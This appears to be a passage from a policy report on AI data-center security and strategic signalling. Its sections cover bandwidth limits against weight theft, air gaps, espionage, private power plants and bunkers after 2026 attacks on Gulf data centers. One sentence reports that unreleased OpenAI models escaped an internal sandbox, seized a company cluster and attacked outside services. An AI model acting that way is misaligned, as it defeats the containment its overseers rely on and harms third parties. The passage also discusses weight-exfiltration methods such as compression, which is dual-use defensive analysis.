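AI companies usually describe their security by the attackers they aim to stop and seldom claim a RAND level. When Anthropic activated the third level of its own safety policy in May 2025, it said the new measures, including limits on outgoing data, were meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. That roughly matches the assessment of the outside reviewers who placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. RAND warned that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial, so a rival has little reason to trust a company's own claim to have met one.

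### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data stops weight theft by making it too slow. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack.

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them out over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 185 days. The thief would need to stay hidden that whole time, and the model would be out of date by the end.

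Thieves can shorten the transfer by compressing the file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per parameter is feasible, and a thief can retrain the stolen model afterward to repair some of the damage from compression. If the 2-terabyte model stores each parameter in 16 bits, compression to one bit cuts the transfer time from 185 days to under 12. The owner would have to lower the upload limit to about 60 kilobits per second to make the transfer take half a year again. Despite this, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) rates upload limits among the simplest and most effective defenses.

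A strict limit on output bandwidth also restricts how many customers a service can handle. If a chat service sends each user 20 words a second, at roughly 48 bits a word, a million simultaneous users need about 1 gigabit per second, which is fast enough to copy the weights out in an afternoon. A limit of 1 megabit per second would leave room for about a thousand users. Pictures and video need far more bandwidth than text. RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits. Some called them extremely useful with almost no side effects, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

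Text compresses much better than weights do, so defenders have some room to limit outgoing data while still serving text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a design in which the most capable model never writes to customers. A weaker model at the gateway asks it questions, receives very short answers, and writes the full text itself.

The Task Force's draft enforces the bandwidth limit in hardware, so it holds even if hackers control everything behind it. Weights stay in "enclaves", isolated parts of an already isolated network, and each enclave must fit inside one building. Anything too big for the connection travels between buildings on encrypted disks. The Task Force admits that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. In that case, protecting the weights from theft would hinder dispersal, one of the main protections against missiles, and leave the owner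 with a single large target.

Some secrets are small enough to get past any limit. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal a valuable technique. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which outsiders worked out approximate weights or details of a model's design by querying it through its normal interface.

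Progress reports get through too, since a 3-kilobyte page takes about a fortieth of a second to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. To stop spying, the owner has to inspect or block outgoing traffic as well as slow it down.

### Controls on what comes in

Sabotage over a network depends on getting corrupted data, code or instructions into the site. Under the Task Force's draft, outside data stays in a physically separate staging area while software checks it for poisoned examples and other hidden attacks, and people review whatever the software flags. Inside the enclaves, only code that the owner has tested and cryptographically signed can run. The owner also inspects incoming hardware using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

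A data diode is a device that physically allows data to pass in only one direction. If a site's only connection is a diode pointing inward, the weights cannot leave over the network, but malicious code can still arrive. If the diode points outward, remote saboteurs cannot get in, but a malicious insider can send the weights out. The table compares these designs with other controls. Its entries are inferences from how each control works.

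| Control | Weight theft | Spying on progress | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low limit on outgoing data | Stops it over the network | Little effect | Little effect |
| Inward-only link | Stops it over the network | Stops it over the network | Little effect: a program can do damage without reporting back |
| Outward-only link | Little effect without a limit | Little effect | Stops remote attacks |
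| Screening of incoming data, signed code only | Partial: keeps out many of a thief's tools | Partial | Partial: clever poison may pass |
| Guards, vetting, two-person rules | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Full air gap | Stops it over the network | Stops it over the network | Stops remote attacks |

Guards are hard to classify by purpose. They search bags at the exit for stolen disks and at the entrance for harmful devices, but most of their work protects against both theft and sabotage. The Task Force's draft allows only staff with the highest of five vetting levels to enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and requires two of them to be present at all times. The second person would notice a colleague copying weights or tampering with a server.

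Cutting the number of people with access also makes both theft and sabotage harder, because foreign intelligence services have fewer people they could recruit for either. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could be secure only if a few dozen people or fewer had access to them, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

The drafters are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out the best intelligence services, and say it may need the government's help. Government vetting could alarm a rival more than the guards would, since it would make a company's site look like part of a national program.

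### What an air gap leaves open

A full air gap blocks network traffic in both directions, but Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges whose controls had no internet connection. It probably traveled on USB drives or contractors' computers. Its makers programmed it to recognize its target and act without outside instructions. It changed the centrifuges' speeds while showing the operators normal readings.

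An AI training site offers similar openings because it constantly takes in data, code and spare parts. NIST reports that hardware at the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so replacements keep arriving, and damage from a doctored part could go unnoticed among ordinary breakdowns. The Task Force acknowledges that the best available methods for spotting poisoned data cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. The site also depends on power and cooling, and NIST notes that an attack on either can shut down service.

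An air gap prevents a rival from hacking a facility remotely, but the rival can still recruit an insider or tamper with a supplier. Those methods work only if the rival begins long before it needs them, so a government that expects its target to go offline in a year or two has a reason to plant its tools now.

Air-gapping a cluster prevents its owner from using it to serve customers, which is how most AI companies expect to pay for their chips. It also slows research. In the Task Force's enclaves, programmers cannot try out code interactively, and everything they write must pass testing first. At RAND's SL5, staff may not connect an outside device even to fix a critical fault.

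To reduce that sacrifice, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that run only finished models, using one-way links and extremely simple, mathematically checked components. It concludes that builders could start today with proven technology, a marked change from 2024, although this applies only to a narrow kind of site. Connections would be few and the software fixed, so RAND recommends the design for national security and emergency response, not general use. Fixed software also makes a cluster poorly suited to developing better models, so such a site looks more like protection for existing weights than preparation for a breakout.

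An isolated training cluster is more worrying. Isolating its biggest cluster is very expensive for a company that lives by selling access to its models. The Task Force's drafters expect this to change as labs near full automation, because a frontier model will then earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. A lab approaching a breakout would therefore lose less by isolating its cluster. By the logic of costly signals, a rival should be more suspicious of a big air-gapped training cluster than of a small one, and most suspicious if its owner has stopped selling its best model.

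Air gaps can also have innocent explanations. *Securing Intelligence*, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI for defense, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. NIST suggests that some owners may need physical isolation to keep training data untainted and to comply with privacy law. These reasons fit government systems and hospital records better than a gigawatt campus. Owners may also isolate a cluster to contain the AI itself. IFP reports that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped an internal sandbox, took over a company cluster and attacked outside services.

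### The cybersecurity dilemma

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies the security dilemma to computer networks. Governments break into each other's networks to prepare attacks, but also to defend themselves, because the best way to learn what a rival is planning is often to read its files. Both purposes require getting in early and staying hidden. A government that finds an intruder usually cannot tell whether the intruder is preparing an attack or gathering intelligence for defense, so it tends to assume the worst.

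Suppose an American lab finds Chinese hackers in its network. They may be watching for signs of a breakout, which supporters of MAIM would consider stabilizing, or they may be planning to copy the weights or corrupt the next training run. The same access would serve all three purposes, so the lab will remove the hackers and close the gap they used.

Beijing then cannot tell why it has lost its view of the lab. The lab may have improved its security, as any competent company would, or it may have something new to hide. If Beijing had relied on its spies to warn it of a dash, it now has to plan without that warning. A government that expects total defeat may prefer to act on its last good information. Beijing is therefore less secure than before, even though the lab's owner has added no offensive capability.

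The Task Force's six-month switch would make this worse, because the spies would lose access as a lab was getting close to automated research. If an owner isolated its network years earlier, when there was little to hide, a rival would have less reason to connect the loss of access with a breakthrough. The owner would lose more business by isolating early, which is partly why a rival would take the gesture somewhat seriously.

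IFP, like Mazarr, wants the United States to keep its own secrets while learning more about other countries' AI. Its recommendations include better protection for American model weights and ways to monitor foreign AI computing without the other country's cooperation. If China did the same, both governments would begin to lose their existing sources and would have to try harder to break in to replace them.

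Even with a closed network, a rival could usually still learn something from recruited employees, satellites, job advertisements and loose talk. The leaks that RAND describes in its work on algorithms would also help spies who want only a rough idea of progress. The owner could make up for what spies can no longer see by sharing information that the rival can check. Otherwise, the rival would have only the owner's word that the closed network is meant to keep thieves out.

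### Which designs look most like theft protection

Measures that make a stolen model useless are the easiest to recognize as theft protection. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposal by the company OPAQUE under which weights would run only on chips approved by the weights' owner. This would not prevent sabotage or hide anything from spies. The proposal is also some way from practical use, since the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

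A low hardware limit on outgoing data slows theft and takes away almost none of a rival's ability to watch or interfere, as long as the owner leaves incoming traffic under ordinary controls. Any well-run site will have some incoming controls to keep out criminals, so the limit is evidence only about that one measure, not about the whole site. The Task Force says that the right building rules depend on whether an owner fears only theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage. If it published a separate set of rules for each case, a lab could show that it had built to the theft-only set.

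A state planning a dash would also want guards and access controls, so a rival can't infer the owner's intentions from finding them at a site. They still reassure the rival because they leave it able to interrupt a dash. That reassurance lasts only while the network stays connected, and an owner can unplug a cable in minutes. Preparing to work offline takes longer, because the owner needs secure rooms, staging areas and people trained to use them. A rival would watch for that preparation, and would worry about a lab that had finished it even if the lab were still online.

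Full air gaps, strict vetting and rules that allow only signed code are the hardest measures to classify as defensive or breakout-oriented, because each stops a thief and a saboteur in the same way.

An experiment could test whether a facility can be protected against theft without also being protected against sabotage. A government could hire testers with state-level skills to attack two copies of the same facility, one with only a hard limit on outgoing traffic and the other with a full air gap. At each, the testers would try to steal the weights, follow the progress of a training run and corrupt it. If they failed to steal the weights from the first site but succeeded at the other two tasks, the limit would count as theft protection and little else. If the limit held only when the owner also locked down incoming traffic, the two kinds of protection would not be separable. RAND's SL4 already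 calls for repeated attempts to steal the weights but has no matching test for sabotage, which was outside its scope. IFP's proposed government prototype would be a natural place to run both tests.

The same facility could be used to measure how long an owner needs to go from a limited connection to a working air gap. If the change takes months, a rival that sees it begin has time to ask questions, but if it takes days, the rival gets little warning even when the original design was honestly meant only to prevent theft.

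Data on who adopts air gaps would also help. If hospitals, banks and second-tier AI companies isolate large clusters for privacy or fear of criminals, a rival should treat an isolated cluster at a leading lab as weak evidence of a planned breakout. It would be much stronger evidence if only the leading labs isolated their clusters, and did so around the time they stopped selling their newest models.

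## On-site power at AI data centers

A rival that cannot reach the computers on an AI site's sealed network may attack the site's power supply instead. Many owners are planning private power plants, which would make such an attack harder. Evidence suggests that most of them want to avoid waiting for a grid connection, so it is hard to judge intent from the plants alone. A rival can learn more from how much fuel an owner stores and whether the site can run without outside help.

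### Backup power, behind-the-meter power and islanding

Most data centers buy electricity from the public grid and keep backup equipment on site. If the grid fails, batteries take over at once and carry the load until diesel generators start. Owners typically want power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that grids in rich countries fail for anything from a few minutes to 10 hours a year, so backup against ordinary failures has to last for hours.

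Behind-the-meter power comes from a plant on the customer's side of the electricity meter, so it reaches the computers without crossing the public grid. It may supplement the grid, replace it until a connection is ready, or replace it for good. Running disconnected from the grid is called islanding, which can last an hour during a blackout or be permanent.

Besides turbines, islanding requires a way to start the generators without outside electricity, which engineers call a black start. The site must also handle sudden changes in demand, because thousands of chips begin and end tasks together. The IEA cites a block of AI computers whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical turbine derived from a jet engine needs about five minutes to reach full output, so batteries have to supply the extra power until then.

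An islanded site also needs spare generators, because a gas turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time. The IEA calculates that a 1-gigawatt site would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines, or more. Any site that relies on its own gas plant needs these extra turbines, though a rival might mistake them for preparation against an attack.

### How many sites make their own power

In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas uses permits, company filings and satellite images to track American data centers that plan to generate their own electricity. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) covers on-site gas plants worldwide, and Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects* reports a count of American plants by the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor. Their totals differ widely, and little of the planned capacity exists yet.

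| Source and coverage | Planned | Under construction | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg: gas, worldwide, March 2026 | 114 GW | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Thomas: all types, US, mid-2026 | 90 GW at 59 sites | 1.1 GW | 2 GW at 4 sites |
| Human Progress: gas, US, mid-2026 | 189 GW | Not given | Not given |

Thomas finds that xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis have about three-quarters of the on-site capacity now running in the United States. Stargate Abilene has another 360 megawatts. About 60% of the planned capacity has only been announced or is in early planning, and historically only about 30% of proposed American gas plants have reached operation. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, which would supply 9 to 20 gigawatts of data centers after allowing for spare turbines.

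Battery capacity at data centers is also growing, from about 5 gigawatts in 2025 to a projected 20 to 25 gigawatts by 2030. Batteries help generators keep up with changes in demand but cannot supply power for long. The batteries planned for Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, hold 678 megawatt-hours and can deliver 339 megawatts, so they would last two hours at full output.

Nuclear power is further off. By the end of 2025 technology companies had agreements to buy electricity from 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, compact designs meant for factory production. Most are informal, and the IEA does not expect the first reactors until around 2030. Companies have also signed firm contracts with existing nuclear plants, but electricity delivered over the grid does not let a site run in isolation.

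### Why owners build private plants

In the parts of Virginia with the most data centers, connecting a new one to the grid can take up to seven years, according to Thomas. The main utility in central Ohio stopped accepting new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025. In Texas, the queue of large customers grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 gigawatts by November 2025.

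Waiting for a grid connection costs an AI data center far more than paying for expensive on-site power. Thomas estimates that a data center can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. The IEA puts the full cost of on-site gas power from less reliable turbines in the United States at $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, against as little as $60 for grid power in Texas and Louisiana. A 1-gigawatt site running at 70% of capacity uses about 6.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so on-site power would add $0.7 billion to $1 billion to its annual costs. The revenue from opening one year earlier could cover that premium for ten years or more. This comparison leaves out the other costs of running the site, but the gap is large enough that an owner would have reason to build on-site power without any military motive.

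Waits for large gas turbines have reached five years or more, so developers are buying truck-mounted generators, engines from old Boeing 747s and hundreds of small gas engines. One campus in Texas plans to use 620 of these small engines. Developers choose small units because they can get them sooner and because the failure of one matters less. A plant made of many small units is also harder to disable with a single attack, so a rival could mistake it for a design meant to withstand one.

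Some rules also push owners toward private power. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator disconnect customers larger than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress, and Ohio now approves on-site plants within 45 days. But local opposition has hindered private plants. New Mexico blocked the pipeline that would have fuelled a 2.45-gigawatt plant for OpenAI and Oracle, and a developer working with Microsoft has struggled to get an air permit in New Jersey. Fortune (2026) reports that the governor of Texas has announced a pause on data center approvals.

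The queues for grid connections may shorten. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for large customers. One of them, PJM, runs the grid in Virginia, Ohio and other eastern states. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland 2026) reports that the regulator turned down most of PJM's proposal for cutting power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland 2026) reports that PJM proposed in November to study new customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. If a grid connection took a year or two, delay would be a weaker explanation for a new private plant. But other operators' filings included rules for customers that bring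 their own capacity, which could give owners a new commercial reason to build.

### Why rivals care about the power supply

The MAIM escalation ladder described by Hendrycks and colleagues includes cyberattacks and physical attacks on both power plants and data centers. Delaney counts damage to grid connections as deniable sabotage and expects that missile strikes could also be aimed at the grid.

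Attacking a data center's grid connection is one of the milder physical ways to stop a training run. The attacker can act miles from the site, need not kill anyone, and may pass for a vandal. If the site can run on its own power, a rival has to attack the power plant, its fuel supply or the computers instead. By MAIM's reasoning, on-site power makes a crisis more dangerous because it removes a milder option, as very strong network security does.

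On-site power could also make sabotage less dangerous to bystanders. Attacking a substation may black out a city's homes and hospitals, and fear of that outcome gives a grid-connected site some protection. If a plant serves only the data center, a saboteur can shut down the AI project without cutting power to anyone else. Private power also makes it more practical to build in the remote places that supporters of MAIM prefer. Few owners have chosen such places so far. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, finds that 19 of 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

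An on-site nuclear reactor could run for a year or more without refueling, and an attacker would have to consider that a strike might release radioactive material. That might protect the site better than air defense, and it would alarm a rival accordingly.

### What a private plant leaves exposed

If a gas plant has only one pipeline and someone cuts it, every turbine stops at once, including any spares. The IEA suggests either separate diesel generators or dual-fuel turbines, which can burn gas or liquid fuel, with the liquid fuel stored on site. According to S&P Global, more than 80% of the on-site generation announced in North America would run on gas, and companies plan new or larger pipelines to supply it. Most of these sites would still depend on a vulnerable outside supply, with a gas line in place of a power line.

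The owner can't easily store enough gas to solve this. At the 40% efficiency that the IEA assumes, a gigawatt of turbines burns nearly 6 million cubic meters of gas a day. Liquefied gas is compact enough for tanks, but the owner then needs refrigerated storage and equipment to turn it back into gas.

The plant is also a large target. In West Texas, Amazon is developing an 8,000-acre site, and Chevron is building a gas plant for a Microsoft data center about 30 miles away. Fortune reports that the power plants at the two sites could together generate more than 10 gigawatts, and that Amazon's would be among the country's biggest single sources of carbon pollution. Neither plant could be hidden from satellites or put entirely underground, and missiles that cannot reach a buried computing hall could still destroy the turbines, transformers or chimneys.

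Generating power on site also creates new opportunities for covert sabotage. An islanded site needs control software for its turbines and batteries, as well as spare parts and technicians from outside. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that governments have restricted trade in batteries and battery components, so a rival that makes them could refuse to supply them or tamper with them before delivery.

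### How long could an isolated site keep running?

A site that uses 1 gigawatt needs 72 gigawatt-hours of electricity to run for 72 hours. A diesel generator produces about 3.8 kilowatt-hours from each liter of fuel, so the site would burn roughly 19 million liters. That would fill a cylindrical tank 45 meters across and 12 meters high. The table gives the same calculation for other periods.

| Time at 1 GW | Electricity | Diesel | Tanks of that size | What this would cover |
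|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 GWh | 2.6 million liters | One-seventh | A bad year of ordinary grid failures |
| 72 hours | 72 GWh | 19 million liters | 1 | A severe storm or a quick pipeline repair |
| 30 days | 720 GWh | 189 million liters | 10 | A long repair or repeated sabotage |
| 90 days | 2,160 GWh | 568 million liters | 30 | A three-month training run |

Three days of fuel is a plausible commercial precaution. In February 2021 a freeze cut off much of the gas supply in Texas for several days, and an owner who had promised customers constant service would want to be ready for a similar failure. Thirty days of fuel is much harder to justify in a peaceful country with working pipelines, because the owner would have to buy and fill ten large tanks and maintain the fuel to guard against a failure that almost never lasts that long.

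Trucks could extend a small fuel stock, but a gigawatt site would need about 210 deliveries a day of 30,000 liters each, or one every seven minutes. A saboteur could block the roads, and anyone watching the site would notice the traffic.

Fuel also lasts longer if the owner runs fewer computers. The 72-hour stock would power a 250-megawatt cluster for 12 days if the owner shut down everything else. A rival should therefore compare the fuel stock with the power demand of the largest training cluster as well as that of the whole site.

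Stored fuel is more revealing than turbines because a dash and an ordinary business need to withstand outages of different lengths. A chat service loses customers within minutes of a power cut. Thomas points out that a training run can save its progress and resume after a short interruption, so a lab in a dash could tolerate a few hours without power. It would worry about a rival that could keep the power off for weeks. Large fuel stocks protect against that, while turbines fed by a single pipeline do not.

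The ability to run in isolation from the grid, called islanding, is useful evidence of breakout planning mainly at sites that already have a good grid connection. At a site still waiting for one, islanding lets the owner open on time. Meta's plant in El Paso, Texas, will run off-grid for its first five years, and two campuses in Utah and West Virginia plan to have no utility connection at all. Some of the equipment these developers buy comes standard with engines that can start without outside power. A rival that treated every islanded site as a breakout site would raise many false alarms.

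A rival should pay more attention when a site combines weeks of stored fuel, generators that can burn it, and successful tests of running entirely without the grid or the pipeline. Even then, the owner may fear an attack by a third country. For example, backup power is part of the redesign of AI sites in the United Arab Emirates after the 2026 attacks. Above-ground tanks also burn easily, so they would help more if the pipeline were cut than if missiles were aimed at the site.

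### Could commercial motives hide strategic ones?

The rush for private power would help a government planning a breakout. The government could let companies build the plants for their own reasons, approve them quickly, and take control of them later. Its rivals would see ordinary commercial construction. FERC has described getting power to data centers quickly as critical to both national security and the innovation economy. American agencies often use such language, but a Chinese analyst could reasonably quote it.

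Even if a company built its plant only to avoid a grid connection queue, a later government could use it for a breakout dash, since, as Jervis pointed out, intentions can change. But most of these plants could not support a long dash under attack without a second pipeline or a large fuel stock, and building either would give a rival some warning.

Rivals might try to infer an owner's motive for on-site power from what the owner does once a grid connection arrives. The IEA says that xAI scaled down its turbines in Tennessee, initially more than 400 megawatts, once a 150-megawatt connection came online, which suggests that the turbines were a stopgap there. But Thomas reports that xAI has since added dozens of temporary turbines at its nearby site in Mississippi, so its total has grown.

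An owner who keeps running private turbines after getting a grid connection may only be saving money. Most of the $180 to $220 cost per megawatt-hour comes from building the plant. With gas at about $4 per million British thermal units, fuel costs about $34 per megawatt-hour, well below the $60 grid price. It would be more surprising if an owner turned down a connection even as backup, or built a new islanded plant where a reliable connection was available just as soon.

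Disclosure could help separate the two motives, if the owner published or showed inspectors the following facts.

| Disclosure | Consistent with avoiding a queue | Harder to explain commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel storage, in hours at full load | Hours to about three days | Several weeks |
| Grid-link contract | Early application, large enough for the site, with a delivery date | No application, or a refused offer |
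| Plan for the generators once the grid arrives | Backup, or power sold to the grid | Permanent isolation at extra cost |
| Gas supply | One pipeline, or a second to meet growing demand | Spare pipelines on separate routes |

A grid-link contract must state how much electricity the owner has reserved. The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) reports that one of the new services FERC has ordered PJM to offer would let a customer reserve 0 megawatts. A site could then have a grid connection but no right to draw power from it. A large reservation would confirm that the owner wants grid power, but it would not show that the site cannot run alone, because the owner could still disconnect.

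Existing rules provide some of this information. Air permits often list turbine models and capacities. FERC has told PJM to require meters and live data links from customers that use the new services, and to publish yearly figures for each zone. But those figures won't describe individual sites, and PJM will have little reason to collect data from a site with no grid connection. PJM's new 50-megawatt limit on how much demand customers can offset with their own generation also excludes backup power, where stored fuel is most likely to be.

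Owners would have good reasons to withhold exact fuel levels, because a saboteur who knew that a site had 40 hours of diesel would know how long to keep its pipeline shut. An owner could instead promise that its tanks hold no more than 72 hours of fuel. Inspectors could check the size of the tanks without entering the computing halls, and the owner could not exceed the limit by much without building more tanks or bringing in fuel by truck. The limit would be a small burden for a commercial owner, but a state planning a breakout would have to rely on pipelines that a rival might cut, unless it had secured several.

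The coming years will test the commercial explanation. If grid connections become quicker and most owners take them, keeping their turbines only for backup or cheap power, rivals can treat private plants as weak evidence of intent. Rivals should also compare fuel storage at leading training sites with that at ordinary cloud data centers on the same pipelines. If both keep a day or two of diesel, the fuel is probably for reliability. If only the leading labs build tanks that hold a month's supply, they are preparing for something that the other data centers do not expect.

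## Burial, dispersal and air defense after the 2026 attacks on Gulf data centers

An owner who expects to be bombed has good reason to scatter computers, dig tunnels and buy interceptors, whatever the computers are for. In 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf and threatened one of the world's largest AI projects, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) began to redesign that project. The redesign is the only large real case of a government planning to protect an AI site from strikes, so it helps test whether such protection is a sign of breakout.

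### From the March strikes to the September redesign

After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began the war in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. At the start of March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from firefighting. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, Balents (2026) calls the drone strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private-sector data centers in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a target list with dozens of facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American firms.

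The AWS sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms. Chan (2026) points out in *Iran's revenge* that these keep out intruders but do nothing against missiles. AWS relied on redundancy instead. It divides each region into at least three physically separate zones within 100 kilometers of one another, so that other buildings can take over when one fails. Mike Chapple, an IT professor whom Chan interviewed, said that losing several data centers in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. AWS told customers to move their computing out of the Middle East, and its services there were still disrupted in September.

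On April 3 the Revolutionary Guard released a video about Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the video threatened the site's "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States went ahead with attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure. A ceasefire followed within days, but Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the Gulf sites remained targets.

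Iran was retaliating against the United States and trying to restrain it. The threat had nothing to do with anyone's lead in AI.

The Emirati government began reviewing its plans soon after the first attacks. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the review as of September, citing six unnamed people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. The original plan was a single 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

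| Part of the plan | Status in September 2026 | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| First phase: 1 gigawatt, $30 billion | Under construction and expected to continue, with changes to protect it from the air | Two people |
| The rest of the campus | Likely to go to several places across the country | Four people |
| Drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment | Planners are working them into the redesign | Three people |
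| Blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling | Likely | One person |
| Some sites underground | Under consideration | Four people |
| Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains | Under consideration | Two people |

Only the first phase is settled. Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and schedules. G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project, neither confirmed nor denied the redesign. It said that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. A later article, Stan (2026), presents the split as fact in its headline, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, but repeats Reuters' caveats in the text.

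### What a third country's attacks explain

If the UAE adopts every measure on the list, it will have taken every step that MAIM's supporters regard as fortification, and added dispersal and spare power. The threat from Iran is enough to explain all of these measures. The review followed the attacks by days or weeks, and interceptors and jammers suit the weapons Iran was using. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that the government is also considering moving parts of Dubai's new airport underground, a project with no plausible link to a race for superintelligence.

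The UAE has not refused transparency or talks, so it doesn't meet the conditions under which Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as proof of belligerence. But the case makes it harder to use bunkers as a simple warning sign. Leaving facilities exposed had become too risky even for a peaceful owner, so going without protection no longer worked as a signal of peaceful intent.

If the UAE had agreed to a ban on fortification in 2025, it would have had to choose between breaking the agreement and leaving a $30 billion project exposed to an enemy that had threatened it by name. Governments could exempt countries under attack, but a state planning a breakout would then look for an adversary to justify fortifying its facilities, and most large states have an adversary they could cite.

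### How hard is it to bury an AI site?

Hendrycks and colleagues think no state can realistically escape sabotage by building underground. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling today's small underground sites, and an owner who later wanted ten times as many chips could hardly enlarge the bunker. Saboteurs would also have years to interfere with construction. The paper gives no source or calculation for its time and cost figures, but they can be compared with the time and cost of ordinary construction.

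*The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter from Ambition Capital, puts the normal schedule for a concrete data center at 18 to 36 months. A bunker that took three to five times as long would take 4.5 to 15 years. Meta put up five large fabric-covered halls in about three months. The record capacity of a single AI site has been doubling every ten months, so a bunker that matched today's record and opened in 4.5 years would have about one-fortieth the capacity of the largest site by then. That pace probably can't last so long, but even at half the pace, the bunker would have less than a sixth of the largest site's capacity.

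The cost claim depends on the size of the site. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives an average construction cost of $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, excluding chips and servers. The table assumes that the $30 billion for Stargate UAE's first gigawatt includes construction at that rate, and that burial multiplies only the construction part. Hendrycks and colleagues give no multipliers for cost, so the table uses those from the claim about building time.

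| Size of site | Above ground | Buried, construction costs 3 times as much | Buried, construction costs 5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $30 billion | $51 billion | $73 billion |
| 5 GW | $150 billion | $257 billion | $364 billion |

"Several hundreds of billions" is plausible for a campus of several gigawatts but looks too high for one gigawatt. The bigger site costs $150 billion before excavation. Burial might roughly double that cost, which would hurt a company but might not stop a government that believed world dominance was at stake. The delay is probably a stronger deterrent than the cost.

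Sources disagree about whether underground data centers are expensive. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, describes data bunkers as a costly niche that attracted new interest after the AWS strikes. DataSpan's *The Pros and Cons of Underground Data Centers*, a vendor's guide, says they can be cheaper and faster to build than ordinary sites because a disused mine or quarry already provides the outer shell. Both can be right, since only some owners have to excavate. But the sites listed in TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers*, among them a nuclear-era bunker in Britain and an archive in Svalbard, are a poor guide to an AI campus, since an archive, for example, gives off very little heat.

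Heat is the strongest engineering argument against burial. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. If cooling water warms by 10°C passing through a 1-gigawatt site, pumps must lift about 24 cubic meters of it to the surface every second. The surrounding rock can't absorb the heat instead, because a single day's output would warm about 2 million cubic meters of rock by 20°C. Ground conditions cause problems even for ordinary sites. Climateer Investing (2026) quotes an engineer at the design firm Stantec who warns that heat from buried electrical equipment is hard to remove in some soils, and one at the consulting firm Jacobs who says that unstable or corrosive soils can delay a project.

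A buried data center's coolers have to stay on the surface. Destroying them would stop the computing but leave the chips intact, so the owner could start again after replacing the coolers. A rival's attack would therefore cause a delay of uncertain length rather than a lasting setback.

The war provided a small test of the claim about exposure during construction. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah, reports that state-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus throughout the war, after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the fighting. But Iran had made only a conditional threat, and a superpower that thought a bunker would decide its future would try much harder to stop construction.

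The limits that Hendrycks and colleagues describe seem roughly right for a gigawatt training campus, though only a detailed engineering design could confirm the multiples. The limits hardly apply to a 10- or 20-megawatt vault for military data and backup copies, which is closer to what the UAE is reportedly considering for its mountains.

### Dispersal, air defense and burial suggest different things

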